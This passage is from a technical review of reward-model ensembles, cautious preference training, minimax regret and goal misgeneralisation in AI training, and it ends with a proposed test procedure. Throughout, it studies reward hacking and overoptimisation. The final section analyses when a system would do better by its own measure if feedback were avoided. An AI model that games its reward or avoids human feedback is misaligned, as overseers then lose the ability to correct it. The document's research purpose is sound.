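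In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and returned the one with the highest score. All three rules beat a single reward model by about 30%, or by about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With flipped labels, the averaging rule eventually led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. In a second test, which used reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

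Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using data labelled by people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs often disagreed about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both worked better than one model. But all the members of an ensemble shared some errors. Systems trained for factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

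They also tried the minimum and found that it did worse than the average, the median and the average minus a standard deviation. To use the minimum, they first had to fix each reward model's zero point, so they penalised reward models whose scores for the two responses in a comparison did not add up to about zero.

The two studies may have reached different results for the minimum because their labels contained different errors. A habit of human raters, such as favouring long answers, pushes all the reward models towards the same mistake, while random flips do not. Hahami and colleagues add that the minimum discards all of an ensemble's scores except the lowest, which can hurt performance when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated.

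### Errors that every judge shares

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an ensemble with a shared bias still converges as the ensemble grows, but to the policy that is best for the biased average reward.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble can help. They treat each judge's score as the response's true quality plus an error. If the errors of J judges all have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of the judges' average score has variance

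σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The judges' expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around their average, is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error approaches ρσ² instead of zero as the number of judges grows. Disagreement among the judges shrinks as the correlation rises, so they can agree closely while their average is badly wrong. A rule that lowers a response's score when the judges disagree gives no protection in that case.

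An ensemble of J judges with average correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In an experiment with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the equivalent number above 1.8.

The true figure may be higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and that reference judge's errors appear in the measured error of every member. Suppose four members make independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference judge's errors also have a variance of 1. The measured correlation between the members' errors is then 0.5, and the four members appear to be worth only 1.6 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab show that a second reference with independent errors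 would remove this distortion.

The judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were two points better. Designers need outside evidence of quality to tell these cases apart. The harm also grows as the system chooses among more responses. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, apart from any constant for the prompt, the average overrates the best of K responses by at most √(2v log K), where v bounds the spread of the average's error. Going from 2 responses to 32 multiplies this limit by about 2.2.

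In a direct comparison of the rules, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored the answers so that each rule could pick one per problem. The average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the uncertainty-penalised average for 13 each, and the single judge that had looked best beforehand for 9. The first three differ by at most one problem, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer any of them. It does favour using several judges, since five did slightly better than one on average and overrated their chosen answers less. But only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, and just 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, which limited how well any rule could do.

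### Cautious training of language models

Other researchers build caution into the training itself. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into several parts and trains one language model on each. It then gives every response the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, apart from a correction for each prompt, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

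For example, suppose one model gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Averaging makes the second response the least likely, at 0.25. Taking the lower probability for each response gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, making the second response the most likely. Like the compromise car, it is not the top choice in either case but is acceptable in both. The uncertainty is again about the reward, since each model amounts to a different estimate of what people want.

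Ordinary DPO's win rate against the original model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At its best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons when applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% when applied to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation won 70.7% and 82.8% at its best point. However, those two methods rely on knowing how the responses in the data were generated, which was unknown here. The comparisons also do not separate the effect of taking the minimum from the effect of having several models, which would require testing an average over the same ensemble.

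Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO does nearly as well as any policy whose usual responses are well represented in the data. The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses. For X prompts, A responses and a failure probability of δ, it uses an ensemble of at least 3.5 × log(XA²/δ) models, which comes to 67 for 1,000 prompts, 100 responses and a δ of 0.05. The experiments needed only two or three models, and with the 7-billion-parameter models a larger ensemble did worse because each member had less data. The theorem therefore doesn't explain PEPO's encouraging results in practice.

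Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured the drawbacks of cautious training. They multiplied the usual penalty for departing from the original language model by the variance of the estimated reward, so the model changes least where the reward is most uncertain. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward model, they trained 80 cautious policies and 80 ordinary ones.

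With the language model GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, the chance of ending up worse than the original model fell from 29% to 5%. It also fell in the other six combinations, though in two of them by only five percentage points. Average performance did not differ significantly in any of the seven. This is good evidence that caution can reduce the risk of a bad result with little loss of average performance when the errors are random. But in six of the seven combinations, the researchers drew noisy rewards from an interval and defined the true reward as its midpoint. This made the rewards right on average, so those tests could not show what happens when rewards are wrong in a consistent direction.

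### Whether caution can make reward hacking worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution in one stage of training can do harm in the next stage. They used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter language model on a fixed set of comparisons, at three levels of caution. Caution here means a stronger pull towards the original model, not a worst-case choice over candidate preferences. They then trained each version further on mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models, and measured how many problems it answered correctly.

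Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by dividing the learned reward and true accuracy each by its starting size, then adding up the gap between them over the periods when it is positive. Damage rose with caution, from 31.1 at the lowest level to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. They suggest that cautious training leaves a model with a narrow range of responses, on which the reward models disagree and which further training can exploit. The average disagreement did rise with caution, from 1.80 to 2.09.

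The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so a perfect rank correlation across three settings is not statistically significant, although the paper reports that it is. All the models came from one family. The caution setting also changed the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the first stage may not account for the whole difference.

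The proposed mechanism does not fit the measurements well either. The paper proposes that more caution lowers entropy, a measure of how varied the model's responses are, but its proof derives the opposite. The measured entropy was nearly the same at all three levels of caution. The cautious models' responses were also closer to the reward models' training data, but the original explanation required them to be further away.

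Another problem is that the damage measure ignores periods when the gap was negative, which was most of the time. A negative gap means that accuracy had risen more than the learned reward, relative to where each began. For the least cautious version, the gap reached about minus three million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the paper then divides by a tiny constant. The study gives designers a reason to test both stages of training together, but it does not establish that caution increases reward hacking.

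### Regret over training environments

In the main test of minimax regret, the reward is known and the agent is uncertain which environment it will face. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top left corner during training, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well as one that has learned to find cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the first mouse still runs skilfully to the corner. This failure, in which a system keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

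Each maze is a level, and going to the corner is the proxy goal. On an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. On an informative level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. In this setup, returns lie between 0 and 1, and informative levels make up a share α of training and a larger share δ of deployment. The first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average in training, but is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than δC short of the best return there.

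To see why, suppose a policy always pursues the proxy goal, and therefore does badly on the true goal on every informative level. It loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on informative ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are informative, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this policy. If every deployment level is informative and C is 0.9, the policy loses more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but it does not show that training will.

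The second theorem concerns training to minimize maximum regret. Any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable is also within ε of the best average return under every distribution of levels. The proof relies on the mouse seeing the whole level. One policy can then act optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, however rare the level was in training.

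This guarantee does not apply to uncertainty about preferences, because an assistant can't see which preference is true the way the mouse can see where the cheese is. Even with the signal, no plan in the car example has an expected regret below 1.25 under both preferences. For agents that cannot see the whole level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a weaker bound that allows for the regret no policy can avoid.

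Their experiments used three tasks. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and training levels usually had many chests and few keys, so a mouse could learn to value keys for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of informative levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every policy on informative levels.

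The averaging method drew training levels at random from a fixed distribution. It misgeneralised until informative levels made up about 10% of training in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second.

The regret methods kept a collection of levels on which the current policy seemed to have the most regret, and trained on those more often. One method could only reuse levels it had already drawn, while a more advanced method, ACCEL, also made random changes to them. Both need an estimate of the best possible return on each level, for which the researchers tried the highest return seen so far and, as an idealised alternative, the exact value calculated by a separate program.

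With the cheese in the corner, all the regret methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were informative, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of informative levels tested, down to 0.001%. Every other combination failed below some threshold, because a method can't train more often on a level it has never encountered. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into an informative one. When the researchers allowed such changes, ACCEL could succeed even if the original training distribution contained no informative levels.

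The task with keys and chests produced the clearest failure. ACCEL did worse than the averaging method when it used the highest return seen so far as its estimate of the best possible return. Informative levels had few chests, so the mouse rarely achieved a high return on them by chance. As a result, ACCEL underestimated how much better the mouse could have done and gave those levels too little training. Minimax regret depends on knowing the best possible return, and a poor estimate of it can remove the rule's advantage.

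Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that training for the highest worst-case return can misgeneralise when some levels offer little return to any policy. For example, if one maze has no route to the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so the rule does not favour policies that do well in the other mazes. The same weakness let a buyer who wanted no car at all determine what the worst-case agent bought.

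The main limitation for designers who are unsure of the reward is that these methods assume it is reliable on the rare levels. The reward function may be wrong on exactly those levels, and training on them more often would then teach the system the wrong goal more thoroughly.

### A test procedure

Designers can compare the rules by applying each to the same reward models, with the same zero point and unit. They also need a measure of quality that was not used in training, such as exact answers or ratings from people who did not label the training data. They can then run four checks related to the problems described so far.

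**Calibration.** A system is well calibrated if, when it gives a response an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response about 80% of the time. Designers should check this on responses from the optimised system as well as on ordinary test data, because the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained diverged mainly after optimisation. Hahami and colleagues note that the usual training data treats a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99%. They suggest keeping the raters' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The experiments above mostly report accuracy, disagreement or final performance, and leave calibration after optimisation largely untested. For example, Coste and colleagues' reward models predicted 60–75% of held-out comparisons correctly, but this does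 not show whether their probabilities were right.

To measure how correlated reward models' errors are, designers can subtract an outside measure of quality from each model's score and correlate the differences. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes any constant attached to that prompt. If the outside measure is noisy, they need a second one whose errors are independent of the first. The measurement is easiest for tasks with checkable answers. Afrin and Shihab found that two learned judges, held out as references, had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. They also derived an upper limit on the harm from shared errors, but with 80 pairs of responses it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise limit would require about 100,000 pairs. Shared errors therefore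 remain largely unmeasured on open-ended tasks, where preferences matter most.

**Performance lost to caution.** For each rule, designers should report both average quality and the chance of doing worse than the original system, over many training runs and at several strengths of optimisation. Banerjee and colleagues come closest to doing this. The tests should also include unfamiliar options that are good, like the pot of gold, because a cautious rule will appear to lose no performance if every unfamiliar option is harmful. The language-model experiments did not test good unfamiliar options separately. They also did not compare averaging, the minimum and minimax regret on the same set of reward models, so we can't tell from them how much of any loss comes from the choice of rule.

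**Choices after feedback.** The last check is whether the system still follows its plan after it learns the answer to a question. Designers can choose a question with two possible answers and a list of 32 responses. A plan consists of one response for each answer, so there are 1,024 plans, few enough to evaluate them all. Designers store the best plan under each rule and then ask the question. After the answer, they reweight each reward model by how well it predicted that answer, apply each rule again, and count how often the new choice differs from the stored one. They should also record how much each change gains or loses under every reward model.

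An averaging system that updates exactly should never lose by choosing again after an answer. Retraining the reward models instead of reweighting them will change some choices at random, so the rate at which the averaging system's choices change is a baseline for the other rules. A system that uses the lowest score in an ensemble ignores the weights. Unless the designers drop or retrain a reward model, it makes the same choice after either answer, even if its best plan was to respond differently to each. It may therefore behave like the worst-case agent that planned to follow the buyer's signal and then bought the compromise.

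Designers can use the same data to check whether a rule gives the system a reason to avoid feedback. They compare the best score available before the question with the average of the best scores the system would calculate after each possible answer. If that average is lower, a system that foresees its own choices would do better by its own measure if nobody answered.

None of these studies tests for either problem. In some, the reward models or the comparisons stay fixed once optimisation begins, and in the maze experiments the system trains on the true reward. The systems never receive feedback about what people want that could make them abandon their plans.
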